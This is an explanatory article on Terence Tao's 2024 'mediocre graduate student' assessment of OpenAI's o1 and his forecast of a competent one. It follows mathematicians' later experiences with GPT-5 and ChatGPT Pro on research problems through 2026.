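# Terence Tao's "mediocre graduate student" verdict on OpenAI's o1 and his forecast of a competent one

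## The three trials behind the September 2024 verdict

Terence Tao is a mathematics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who works on harmonic analysis, partial differential equations, combinatorics and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine, he won the Fields Medal in 2006 in part for a proof about evenly spaced patterns among the prime numbers. In September 2024 he tried a prototype of OpenAI's new language model, o1, on three tasks of the kind that come up in mathematical research, and posted the results on the social network Mastodon. One session reminded him of advising a mediocre graduate student. He predicted that one or two further rounds of improvement, together with better links to other mathematical software, might bring such a model to the level of a competent student.

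OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The company's earlier model GPT-4 starts its answer at once and produces it word by word, whereas o1 is a reasoning model, which first generates intermediate working called a "chain of thought". Users see only a summary of this working. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the model became better at correcting its mistakes and at dropping an approach that was not working. In OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025), a recorded conversation with Tao, Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, said the motive was that GPT-4 had a great deal of knowledge but made mistakes on simple puzzles, often because it matched them to a familiar pattern. On the 2024 AIME,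 an exam for the strongest American high-school students, GPT-4o (a later version of GPT-4) solved 9.3 percent of the problems in a single attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6 percent, and the fuller o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4 percent.

Tao's forecast also involves computer algebra packages and proof assistants. A computer algebra package, such as Mathematica or SageMath, simplifies expressions and solves equations exactly, using symbols as well as numbers. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows. Lean has a shared library of formalized mathematics called Mathlib. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in a formal language, known as formalization, is slow. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao (2024) estimated that a correct formal proof was about twenty times as hard to write as an ordinary one. Even an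 expression like "a to the power b" may require the user to specify whether a and b are natural, real or complex numbers. Tao also explained why one might combine these tools with a language model. The tools could catch the plausible nonsense that language models produce when they "hallucinate", and the model could take over some of the tedium of formalization.

### A theorem without its keywords

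The first trial repeated a test Tao had once given GPT-4. He had asked it how to calculate the rate at which the tail probability of a sum of independent random variables decays, leaving out phrases such as "large deviation theory" that would have given the answer away. He wanted to know whether the model could find the relevant result, Cramér's theorem from probability theory, from a loose description.

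It concerns independent random quantities X₁, X₂, and so on, all with the same distribution. When n is large, the average of the first n is very likely to lie close to the mean. Cramér's theorem tells how fast the probability of an exception shrinks. Let Λ(t) = log E[exp(tX₁)], the "logarithmic moment generating function", and suppose that it is finite for every t. For each x, let I(x) be the supremum of tx − Λ(t) over all real t. Then for every x above the mean,

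(1/n) log P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ nx) → −I(x) as n → ∞.

The probability that the average reaches x falls roughly like exp(−n·I(x)). For example, the chance of getting at least 75 percent heads in n tosses of a fair coin falls roughly like exp(−0.13n).

GPT-4 did not find the theorem. Tao called its answer a string of mathematical nonsense, though it did mention the function Λ, the central ingredient. o1 identified the theorem and gave an answer that Tao found "perfectly satisfactory". This is the cleanest before-and-after comparison of the three trials, since the question was essentially the same both times. It is also the least demanding trial, because the task was to find a known theorem and explain it. There is a small doubt about whether the answer had leaked into the prototype's training data. Tao noted that he had mentioned the test on Mastodon without fully revealing the answer, but his June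 2024 article gives both the question and the theorem's name. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training data included such a recent text.

### The session behind the phrase

In the second trial, Tao gave o1 a challenging problem in complex analysis, the calculus of functions of a complex variable. He already knew the solution and had earlier asked GPT-4 to help him write up a proof. o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution, but only with a lot of hints and prodding. It did not come up with the key conceptual ideas, and it made some nontrivial mistakes. Tao found the results better than those of previous models but still slightly disappointing. He wrote that the experience was roughly like trying to advise a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", while previous models had been "closer to an actually incompetent graduate student".

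The phrase describes only the session on the complex analysis problem. It doesn't fit the other two, since o1 had handled the first question well and Tao called the results of the third promising. But others soon quoted it apart from that problem. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage on 15 September, three days after the release of o1-preview. His excerpt begins after Tao's description of the problem and stops before the forecast, so it reads as a verdict on o1 in general. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), an article on Tao's later and much warmer view of AI tools, likewise applies the phrase to tests on "difficult math problems", in the plural.

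Tao's remark about earlier models is broader and has weaker support. On the complex analysis problem, he had used GPT-4 to help write up a proof rather than find one, so the two sessions do not match. He was presumably drawing on his wider experience. In a discussion that OpenAI (2023) published that October, he had likened working with GPT-4 to guiding an undergraduate through a complex problem during office hours. The student can solve it if corrected at every step, but left alone makes a mistake that compounds. He thus compared GPT-4 to an undergraduate in 2023 and to something like an incompetent graduate student in 2024, which suggests that the comparisons were more figures of speech than measurements. GPT-4 had also given Tao a useful idea when he asked it how to prove a combinatorial identity. Most of its suggestions were obvious or generic, but one was generating functions, a technique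 he had overlooked, which solved the problem.

Tao wrote that, if the model was also connected to proof assistants, computer algebra packages and similar software, "it may only take one or two further iterations of improved capability" to reach the level of a "competent graduate student". At that level he could see it "being of significant use in research level tasks". He later clarified the comparison and apologized for what it seemed to imply about human students.

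### A plan for a proof in Lean

In the third trial Tao asked o1 to start formalizing a proof that one form of the prime number theorem implies another. o1 had to break the argument into smaller lemmas and write the statement of each in Lean, without the proofs.

The prime number theorem describes how common primes are among large numbers. In its best-known form, it states that the number of primes below x, divided by x/log x, tends to 1 as x grows. Lecture notes by Siu (2024) introduce a function, ψ(x), that leads to another form. Every power of a prime p has the weight log p, every other whole number has the weight 0, and ψ(x) is the sum of the weights of the numbers below x. In this form, the theorem states that ψ(x)/x tends to 1.

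Deriving the first form from the second shows what a breakdown into lemmas involves. Squares, cubes and higher powers of primes contribute only about √x to ψ(x), so one can drop them. That leaves the sum of log p over the primes below x. Summation by parts, the discrete counterpart of integration by parts, then removes the weights and leaves a count of primes. A textbook might cover this in half a page, but in Lean every step must be stated exactly. Tao had recently proved in Lean that the sum of log p over primes up to x grows like x, so he was well placed to judge the attempt.

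He found that o1 had interpreted the task correctly and that its first breakdown was sensible. The code contained several mistakes, which he attributed to a lack of up-to-date information about Lean and Mathlib in the training data. That diagnosis is plausible, since a model trained on old code would tend to write old code, and definitions and theorems from one version of Lean might break in the next, according to a book review on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). Tao could imagine an equally capable model being extremely useful in formalization projects if someone tuned it on Lean and Mathlib and built it into the editor. This hope is more modest than his forecast about graduate students, since it needs no further gain in general ability.

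Tao reported no GPT-4 attempt at this task, and there were few other results to compare with o1's. That December, Rute (2024) wrote in *is the AI for ITP community sleeping on o1?* that, to his knowledge, nobody had benchmarked any version of o1 on problems in Lean or other proof assistants, because it cost too much.

### One expert, three conversations

Tao linked to the transcripts of all three conversations, so readers could check his account against what o1 had written. Most impressions of a new model can't be checked this way. Tao's account is also more credible because he has the expertise to recognize subtle mistakes.

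Tao's expertise makes the second trial harder to interpret, though. He knew the solution, so he could see at once where o1 had gone wrong and give the hint that would correct it. A mathematician working on an open problem couldn't do that, so the session may well make o1 look like a better research partner than it is. It is also hard to tell how much of the final solution was o1's. Tao had set no scoring rule in advance, such as how many hints separate a mediocre student from a competent one, so another mathematician could have judged the same transcript more harshly or more kindly.

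Chance also affects the results. Tao has compared AI tools to a "probability kernel", a rule that assigns each input a random output, usually somewhere near the right answer. On that view, his three conversations are three random draws, on tasks he chose. They are decent evidence that an expert noticed a real change since GPT-4, and they show in some detail where o1 failed, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often it would succeed on new problems.

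### MathOverflow and Davis's 105 problems

After the trials, Tao gave o1 a question copied word for word from MathOverflow, where research mathematicians answer one another's questions. He called its answer perfect. He conceded that the original page might have been in the training data, but concluded that o1 was on a par with question-and-answer sites for at least some questions of this type, where the difficulty lies in searching the literature by meaning.

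A larger informal test went much worse. *Capabilities and limits of AI on MathOverflow*, a December 2024 post by a computer scientist and longtime member of the site, describes giving o1 about 15 unanswered questions. One attempt yielded a solution and another a useful lead. The post calls most of the rest chaos, with some answers plainly wrong and many others plausible arguments that the experimenter eventually gave up checking. In one case o1 took 58 seconds to reach what later appeared to be the correct construction, but its proof was too opaque to verify. Tao wrote in March 2025 that this success rate largely matched his own experience, and that working this way was still less efficient than pen and paper. His single success is compatible with these many failures, since an old question with a good answer in print mainly requires retrieval, while an unanswered one may require a new argument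 that someone then has to check.

*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) gives a count of right and wrong answers. Ernest Davis, of New York University, spent a couple of weeks after the release testing o1-preview on 105 school- and college-level problems. He and Scott Aaronson had written them in 2023 to test GPT-4 with the plug-ins Wolfram Alpha, which does mathematical calculations, and Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. The table gives the number of completely correct answers.

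| Problem set | Problems | o1-preview | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 48 | 28 | 31 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| Total | 105 | 90 | 47 | 53 |

The total of 90 is slightly uncertain. Twelve of the problems ask whether a round trip through three cities runs clockwise or counterclockwise. Davis ran three of them, saw that o1-preview had found a workable method, and credited it with all twelve. He also describes errors on three numerical problems that are missing from his list of wrong answers. The problems and answers had been online since September 2023, though he doubted that this made much difference. None of these points comes close to accounting for the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4.

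Most of the failures involved space. Asked what an astronaut would see during an eclipse, o1-preview gave the same answers for the far side of the moon as for the near side, as if the moon itself did not block the view. In a problem about a satellite over the poles, it ignored the earth's rotation, which the question had explicitly told it to include. Davis judged that on these problems o1-preview was probably comparable to a strong mathematics or physics major with Wikipedia and a calculator. The problems have short, definite answers, and a student could do well on them without having to find the key idea in a research argument, which is where o1 had needed Tao's hints. Davis's assessment is therefore not necessarily more favorable than Tao's, though it sounds kinder.

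## What the forecast claims and when it falls due

Tao's forecast is a single sentence at the end of his account of the complex analysis session. He gave no date, no probability and no test, so whether it came true depends a good deal on how one reads it.

### The wording

Tao wrote that it "may only take" one or two further iterations to reach the level of a competent graduate student. It seems fair to treat this as a guess that he found reasonably likely, without putting a percentage on it. If "may" expressed only a possibility, the forecast could never fail, because Tao could fairly have replied that he had promised nothing even if progress had stopped after o1. People also rarely name a number as small as one or two unless they take the prospect seriously.

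Tao measured his forecast in iterations "of improved capability", so a release that was only cheaper or faster wouldn't count. He did not say how large the improvement had to be or whether other companies' models counted. The phrase "this tool", later in the sentence, suggests he meant successors of o1, though a rival's model that reached the forecast level of competence in the same period would confirm the substance of what he said.

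Tao's forecast is conditional on integration with other tools, which he added in parentheses. If a model without such tools fell short, that would not prove him wrong, and a model that reached the predicted level without them would have done better than he forecast. In his recorded conversation with OpenAI in December 2024, Tao described one form of integration, in which the model writes its argument in Lean and revises it whenever Lean returns an error message. He said people had already obtained short proofs this way, at about the level of an undergraduate homework assignment. Mark Chen said OpenAI was by then doing somewhat less work on formal mathematics because it wanted to explore reasoning in general. The models could therefore have improved well before anyone connected them closely to a proof assistant.

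Tao's last clause, that he "could see" a competent tool being of significant use in research, is a separate claim. A tool far below a competent student may still be useful, for example in finding a theorem from a loose description, and checking a fairly competent tool's work may take more time than the tool saves.

One of Tao's own projects shows how hard "significant use" is to pin down. In autumn 2024 he launched a collaboration in universal algebra, which studies what follows from given equations. For example, the commutative law, x·y = y·x, does not imply the associative law. The project took about 4,000 equations and asked which of them imply which others, some 20 million small questions in all. Tao had thought the task ideal for AI. By December, he said, traditional brute-force methods could handle perhaps 99 percent of the questions. The AI tools tried so far could recover much of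 this easy part but contributed little to the hard remainder. They could answer real research questions, but mostly ones that software that was cheaper to run could also answer.

### The apology and the interview

Tao's comparison spread quickly, and he later apologized for giving an "incorrect (and potentially harmful) impression" that one could classify human graduate students by a fixed, one-dimensional level of competence. He explained that contributing to an existing research project is only one, relatively minor, aspect of graduate study. A student who is weak at assigned technical tasks but strong in creativity, curiosity or exposition may become the more successful mathematician. Students can also become proficient after a few years at things they first struggled with, but an individual model has no such capacity for long-term growth. Tao inserted the words "static simulation of a"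 wherever the post mentioned a graduate student, including in the forecast. The excerpt that Willison posted on 15 September has the original wording, so Tao probably made the change later.

The insertion also narrows the forecast. A static simulation of a competent student has to perform like one, but it does not have to improve over time. Tao added that, because models do not grow, one can sensibly evaluate them using "static metrics of performance". He accepted for models the kind of fixed measurement he rejected for students, which makes it easier to justify checking his forecast with tests.

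He narrowed the comparison again that October, in an interview with Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, *We’re Entering Uncharted Territory for Math* (Wong, 2024). Tao said people had misinterpreted the phrase. He had been thinking of research assistants, since a project has many tedious steps in which someone already has an idea and must work out the computations by hand. When Wong asked whether o1 was then a mediocre or incompetent research assistant, Tao agreed. He hoped for something like a chess engine. A reasonably good player can guess at a promising move and have the engine look 20 moves ahead. Similarly, a mathematician might suggest an approach and leave the model to spend hours checking whether it works.

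Tao also told Wong that he had tried to guide o1 through a problem he knew how to solve, apparently the one from complex analysis. o1 ignored his first hint and tried something else, which failed. When he pointed this out, it apologized and followed his instructions reasonably well until it got stuck and he had to correct it again. He complained that AI tools may accept a correction and then return to the approach that had just failed, and that each new session starts from nothing. He has more patience with students because even one who fails completely can learn from it, whereas his feedback to GPT-4 might make up 0.00001 percent of the training data for GPT-5.

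The interview doesn't fit the original post perfectly. An assistant who works out other people's ideas doesn't need to supply the key idea, but one of Tao's main reasons for calling o1 mediocre was that it didn't supply it. Competence could mean only carrying out assigned steps reliably, or it could also include finding the key idea at least some of the time. The difference matters because a model might become good at one of these long before the other.

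### Three ways to count iterations

The due date depends on what counts as an iteration. The table gives the result under three possible rules, starting from the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

| Rule | First iteration ends | Second iteration ends |
|---|---|---|
| Every named reasoning model, except "mini" versions | 5 December 2024 (o1) | 16 April 2025 (o3) |
| Larger releases only | 16 April 2025 (o3) | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) |
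| Same length as the step from GPT-4 to o1-preview | March 2026 | September 2027 |

Under the first rule, both iterations pass in about seven months. In its system card (a report on safety tests), OpenAI (2024) called the full o1 "the next model in this series" after o1-preview. Excluding "mini" models, which are smaller and cheaper, is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI already offered o3-mini when o3 came out, so counting o3-mini would bring the second date forward. o1 pro mode is easier to leave out, since OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes it as a version of o1 that uses more computing power to think harder.

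This rule is a problem because the full o1 hardly counted as a future model when Tao wrote. On the day it released o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) also published test results for "the next update, currently in development". It reported that this update performed about as well as PhD students on difficult benchmark tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Answering set questions is a different task from assisting with research, so this result is not necessarily a higher rating than Tao's, though it sounds like one.

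The second rule counts o3 and GPT-5 as iterations but not the full o1. OpenAI (2025) said when it announced o3 that it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning tenfold. Outside experts found that o3 made 20 percent fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. That is a modest gain for what is supposed to be a whole iteration, although the tasks were not specifically mathematical. GPT-5 then merged the company's general-purpose and reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025).

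o3 also went some way towards meeting the condition about tools. o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files. o3 was among the first OpenAI reasoning models that could use every tool in ChatGPT, including the programming language Python, which has libraries for computer algebra. The announcement mentions no proof assistant, so on a strict reading o3 met only half of the condition.

The third rule defines an iteration by elapsed time rather than by model names. OpenAI's *GPT‑4* announcement lists a version called "gpt-4-0314", which points to 14 March, and Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported the release on that day. o1-preview followed 548 days later, or almost exactly 18 months. Another 548 days end on 14 March 2026, and a further 548 on 13 September 2027. Under this rule, a company can't shorten an iteration by giving a small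 update a new name. But the rule rests on a single interval and assumes that progress continues at the same pace, so it allows too much time if progress speeds up.

Tao's own use of "iteration" favors the second rule. He began the same series of posts by calling o1 "OpenAI's new iteration of GPT" and compared it with GPT-4, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o in between, so he was evidently thinking of fairly big steps. The third rule is still useful as a generous outer limit, because it is unclear from the names o3 and GPT-5 whether each was as big a step as the one from GPT-4 to o1.

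Since Tao said "one or two" iterations, each rule gives two dates. A model that was competent by the first date would meet the more ambitious version of the forecast, and the forecast can be judged to have failed only after the second. As of December 2026, both dates have passed under the first two rules, but the second date under the third rule is still nine months away. A model that first became competent in the middle of 2026 would be late under the first two rules and on time under the third.

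### What a competent assistant would do

Tao didn't define a competent graduate student, but he did say that o1 needed many hints, missed the key ideas and made nontrivial mistakes. An observer could look for these faults in a transcript.

All students need some hints, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the model work without any, but it matters how much of the solution a hint contains. An adviser who supplies the missing step, rather than suggesting a general method, is doing the student's work. The cleanest check is to have mathematicians use the model on problems they have not solved. The Atlantic interview suggests two further, modest requirements: the model should act on hints, and it should not return to an approach the user has just shown to fail.

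Key ideas are harder to judge, because an observer could mistake an idea the model took from an obscure paper for an original one. The difference hardly matters for a research assistant, since a student who knows the right paper is a great help. Given what Tao told Wong, requiring original ideas is probably too strict. But a model that never contributed an idea its user had missed would still have one of the main faults Tao found in o1.

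The acceptable rate of mistakes depends on the length of the argument and on whether anything else checks it. Tao noted in December 2024 that one wrong step in a hundred can invalidate a whole proof. If errors are independent and each step is right 99 percent of the time, a hundred-step proof is entirely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the probability is about 90 percent. Tao regarded a 99 percent success rate as acceptable for finding patterns or conjectures, provided there was another way to check the results, but he considered proof assistants basically indispensable for complex proofs. A competent assistant can therefore make mistakes, as long as it or its tools catch most of them before they waste more of the mathematician's time than the help saves.

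A model could satisfy the forecast while relying on a mathematician to choose the problem and plan the approach. At the same December event, Tao said that AI could already help with menial tasks under human supervision but lacked strategic planning, particularly where there was no data to suggest what to do next. He thought that solving research-level questions autonomously would need "quite a few more breakthroughs". This is consistent with his forecast of one or two iterations, because autonomous research is a higher threshold.

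An impressive result would not be enough by itself either. Chen mentioned that OpenAI's models had needed 10,000 samples per problem to reach gold-medal level at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. But a mathematician working through a problem in conversation sees one answer at a time, and would not call a student competent if good answers came that rarely.

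## How mathematicians judged later models in their own work

Tao kept commenting on new models after 2024, and other mathematicians began to publish their own accounts. In spring 2025 he told The Atlantic that the models had become better at reasoning but showed little creativity and still made subtle mistakes. He had made similar complaints about o1 after the complex analysis session, so he doesn't seem to have thought his forecast had already come true.

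### Thirty mathematicians against o4-mini

Other mathematicians were more impressed. In May 2025 thirty of them met privately in Berkeley to write problems that they could solve but that o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, could not. They eventually found ten. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that they were completing a benchmark OpenAI had commissioned from the nonprofit Epoch AI, and that they earned $7,500 for each problem the model could not solve.

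Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level problem. The model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simplified version of the question, and produced a correct solution after about ten minutes. Yang-Hui He, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, said the model was doing what a "very, very good graduate student" would do, and more.

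Taken literally, He's remark would mean that the forecast had come true within eight months. The participants had a financial reason to find problems the model would fail, so they weren't picking tasks that suited it. But they needed problems whose answers they already knew, and solving those is very different from helping with a half-formed research project. He also warned that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation", since it wrote everything with such confidence that people might trust it too much, which is a serious fault when the user doesn't know the answer.

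### GPT-5 on unfinished research

Scott Aaronson, who had written the 105 test problems with Davis, used GPT-5 Thinking on a problem he had not yet solved. Aaronson (2025) explains in *The QMA Singularity* that he and Freek Witteveen were studying QMA, a class of problems for which a quantum computer can check a proposed solution with a small chance of error. A recent method could make one kind of error extremely small, and they wanted to prove that no method of the same general type could do better.

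The missing step concerned a large matrix E(θ) whose entries vary with a number θ. They had to show that its largest eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then stay absurdly close to 1 for a long stretch of θ. GPT-5's first answer took five minutes and was wrong. Aaronson told it how he knew, and after a few more rounds, within half an hour, it suggested studying

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)),

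where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If one of them is very close to 1, its term is enormous, so the sum registers how close the largest eigenvalue comes. The sum is also a rational function of limited degree, which restricts how it can behave as θ varies. Aaronson and Witteveen could check the rest themselves.

Aaronson thought the two of them would have needed a week or two to solve the problem unaided, and that he would have called the idea clever if a student had brought it to him. A year earlier, he had tried similar problems on the reasoning models of the time and got much worse results. He likened the exchange to one with a grad student, then changed this to "grad student or colleague" after a reader called the comparison disheartening.

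Several readers objected that the trick was standard. Sam Hopkins pointed to a close relative in random matrix theory, and Sasho Nikolov to a function that other researchers had used for almost the same purpose. Aaronson conceded that the suggestion should have been obvious to him and Witteveen, but argued that a tool that fills in such insights speeds up discovery. This seems right for Tao's forecast, because a research assistant who knows the standard tricks is valuable. Hopkins also raised a more serious objection, that his own exchanges with chatbots had mostly ended in arguments with hidden errors that took a long time to find. Aaronson had the advantage of seeing at once that the first answer was wrong.

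In October 2025, Tao reported that ChatGPT had helped him answer a question on MathOverflow. The question asked whether the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n is always "highly abundant", meaning that its divisors have a larger sum than those of any smaller number. Tao had a theoretical argument that the answer was no, but he needed specific numbers satisfying certain inequalities to complete a counterexample. He first asked ChatGPT to write a program to search for them, but it would have taken far too long to run. He then went through the calculation with ChatGPT step by step until it found suitable values. He confirmed them with a 29-line program, also written by ChatGPT, that he could check by eye.

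ChatGPT caught several mathematical mistakes in Tao's requests, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says ChatGPT saved him hours solving a math problem* quotes him as saying he encountered no hallucinations. He would probably not have attempted the search without ChatGPT. This is almost exactly the research assistant role he had described to Wong a year earlier.

Tao's other trial that autumn had a more mixed result. He asked ChatGPT-5 Pro whether a topologically spherical surface in space must enclose at least the volume of a unit ball, 4π/3, if its two principal curvatures never exceed 1 in absolute value. Data Party THU's *What Happens When a Fields Medalist Teams Up with ChatGPT‑5?*, a second-hand summary, says that the model found a short proof for star-shaped surfaces, those entirely visible from some interior point.

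Together, the theorems it used give a lower bound on the volume. Let H be the average of the two curvatures and h the distance from the interior point to the tangent plane. Minkowski's formula states that the surface area is the integral of H·h. Since H is at most 1, the area is at most the integral of h, which is three times the volume. By the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, the integral of the product of the two curvatures is 4π. Since that product is at most 1, the area is at least 4π, so the volume is at least 4π/3.

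Papers by two other mathematicians had already treated the star-shaped case with similar techniques. When Tao turned to surfaces that are nearly round, the model made a small algebraic mistake of a kind that specialists also make. It also failed to point out that one of his assumptions about the general problem was wrong. ChatGPT had corrected his calculations in October, but correcting his strategy here would have saved him more time.

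Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at the Collège de France and Cambridge, gave a similarly cautious verdict in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Half of the paper's fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, but Gowers wrote that he had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution to his research. GPT-5 once took 22 seconds to prove a statement he needed, using a lemma he had never heard of, and saved him perhaps one to three hours. When he proposed three ways to construct a certain kind of graph, GPT-5 Pro explained almost at once why each would fail. But when he gave it a vague idea for a proof, it tended to reply that the idea worked and supply details that failed under scrutiny.

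Gowers's rule is that he should be a joint author of a student's paper only if he struggled with the problem and found something that took more than standard expertise. An idea that comes naturally to him because of his experience isn't enough. By this rule, he thought the models were useful in the way a knowledgeable supervisor is, but that their contributions did not merit joint authorship.

### The co-author forecast

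In 2023, before he tried o1, Tao predicted that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics if used correctly. He said at the time that GPT-4 had occasionally suggested a relevant concept but couldn't explain why it was relevant, and that it was not yet a competent collaborator.

In a February 2026 interview, Tao compared AI tools to a junior co-author. The following month, in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) told him that the 2023 forecast was looking good, and Tao replied that he was "pretty pleased".

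This assessment of the 2023 forecast is favorable but casual, and it doesn't settle the forecast about o1, which was expressed in iterations rather than as a year. A co-author sounds more senior than a graduate student, but "if used correctly" leaves the user responsible for choosing suitable tasks and checking the answers. A tool could be trustworthy under those conditions and still lack some of what one expects of a competent student.

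Tao's remarks at a conference that March bear more directly on his o1 forecast, because the forecast's last clause was about significant use in research. OpenAI reported that he called current models "ready for primetime" because in mathematics and theoretical physics AI "saves more time than it wastes". He was using AI to search the literature, write code, make plots, run calculations and test whether an approach was worth pursuing. He considered the models useful assistants but not peers.

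He gave Patel a more detailed estimate, saying his current papers would take five times as long without AI. He wouldn't write such papers without it, though, because much of the extra material is plots, numerical results and fuller references. A paper like those he wrote in 2020 would take him almost as long as before. He still solved the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper. On small tasks, he and the tools caught each other's errors about equally often. But when standard methods left a gap in an argument, following the tools' suggestions usually wasted more time than it saved. The overall saving he reported at the conference therefore came mostly from secondary work.

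Tao also found that the AI tools did not build on partial progress as human collaborators do. Two people working on a problem try an idea, see where it fails, modify it and gradually map out what works. Tao compared the tools to jumping robots that either clear a wall or fall back, and cannot hold on partway up and start again from there. The tools also still forget each session when it ends and so gain no lasting skill, as he had complained in 2024. A competent student would do better on both counts. Tao clarified that he meant a "static simulation" of a student, which excuses the lack of long-term growth, but the inability to build on partial progress within a single project is harder to excuse.

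Reliability was still uneven. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote that a model could answer a complex question more accurately than experts yet make an elementary mistake, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. They thought a fully autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep conjectures, but later results in 2026 made that judgment out of date.

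### One inequality in Tao's own paper

A paper that Tao posted the same month shows how he divided the work. It concerns interpolation, which means finding the polynomial of degree below n that takes given values at n chosen points in the interval from −1 to 1. The "Lebesgue function" λ(x) measures how much errors in those values can grow at x. Paul Erdős had proved that for any choice of points, the maximum of λ over the whole interval is at least (2/π) log n, up to a bounded error. He and Pál Turán asked whether this also holds on every shorter interval, and in 1993 Erdős thought that mathematicians were very far from a proof. Tao (2026) proved that it does in *Local Bernstein Theory, and Lower Bounds for Lebesgue Constants*, along with a lower bound for the integral of λ.

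Tao explained in a post of the same name on his blog, What's new, that AI helped prove the integral bound. He had reduced the problem to a simpler one about a wave P(x), a sum of sines and cosines with frequencies up to n. He needed to show that a product of two factors is at least 8. He guessed that the first factor, the integral of |P| over one period, is at least 4R, where R is the amplitude of the component with frequency n. Google's AlphaEvolve, a search tool, found numerical support for the guess, but Tao did not see how to prove it. ChatGPT Pro identified the type of problem and gave a proof based on a square wave.

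The argument takes only a few lines. Let s(x) be the square wave that equals 1 where the component with frequency n is positive and −1 where it is negative. Its Fourier series contains only the frequencies n, 3n, 5n and so on. Multiplying P by s and integrating cancels all the lower frequencies of P and leaves exactly 4R. Since |s| is never larger than 1, the integral of |P| is at least 4R.

Tao then extended this argument to a wider class of functions with some more help from the model. For the other factor he needed a lower bound of 2/R, which he proved with pen and paper. He then moved from the simplified problem back to the original one. He thought AI might well have been able to help with these steps too.

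ChatGPT Pro contributed an idea that Tao had missed, something o1 had failed to do on the complex analysis problem. The idea was a known technique, and Tao had already isolated the inequality and found good reason to believe it. A competent research assistant could reasonably expect that much preparation.

### Gowers and the sumset problems

Gowers sharply revised his opinion after he was given access to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and tried it on questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson, as he describes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026). Papers like this one introduce a new quantity and pose many questions about it. Supervisors like to give them to beginning researchers because some of the questions probably aren't hard.

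The sumset of a set of integers consists of all sums of two of its elements, including an element added to itself. For {0, 1, 2} the sums are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the sumset has five elements, while the sumset of {0, 1, 3} has six. A set of k integers can have a sumset of any size from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that every size can be achieved using whole numbers no larger than 2ᵏ − 1, and asked whether smaller numbers would suffice.

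ChatGPT found a construction in which the numbers grow only like k². This is the best possible rate, since smaller numbers could not produce enough different sums. Nathanson's construction in effect combined an arithmetic progression, whose sums often coincide, with powers of 2, whose pairwise sums are all different. ChatGPT replaced the powers of 2 with a known type of set that has the same property but contains much smaller numbers. It then easily solved a variant that excludes adding an element to itself.

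Gowers next asked about sums of h elements, for any fixed h. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had obtained an exponential bound for this case, and ChatGPT improved it in two stages.

| Problem | Bound before | Bound after | Time to find and check | Time to write up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two elements | 2ᵏ − 1 | Quadratic in k | 17 min 5 s | 2 min 23 s |
| Sums of h elements, first stage | Exponential in k | Exponential in k^α, for any α > 1/2 | 16 min 41 s | 47 min 39 s |
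| Sums of h elements, second stage | Exponential in k^α | Polynomial in k | 22 min 45 s | 31 min 40 s |

The work on sums of h elements took just under two hours in all. Rajagopal read the final preprint and judged it almost certainly correct, both line by line and in its ideas. He considered the first stage a routine modification of his own work but called the idea behind the second original and clever. He said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two of thought.

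Rajagopal had used geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which four copies of one number add up to the next. These equalities let him control the size of the sumset, but the numbers grow exponentially. ChatGPT instead took numbers u₁, …, uᵣ whose short sums are all different, and included 4u₁, …, 4uᵣ in the set as well. Four copies of each uᵢ still add up to another element, but without a long chain of multiplications, so the numbers can stay fairly small. Rajagopal worked out that numbers up to about k to the power 10h³ are enough when k is large. The true bound is at least of order kʰ, which leaves a wide gap.

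Gowers called the result a "perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He thought it extended Rajagopal's ideas in a nontrivial way but relied on them too heavily to be amazing. A student would have had to digest Rajagopal's paper, look for places where the argument was wasteful and learn the algebraic techniques.

Gowers says that he contributed no mathematics himself. The model had some help from Rajagopal, who says he asked it, through Gowers, whether sets with much smaller numbers could imitate his geometric series. That question identifies the obstacle but doesn't contain the solution, and a supervisor might give a student the same hint. Rajagopal himself had no idea whether such sets existed. By Gowers's rule of the previous November, an idea like this one would arguably have earned a human joint authorship.

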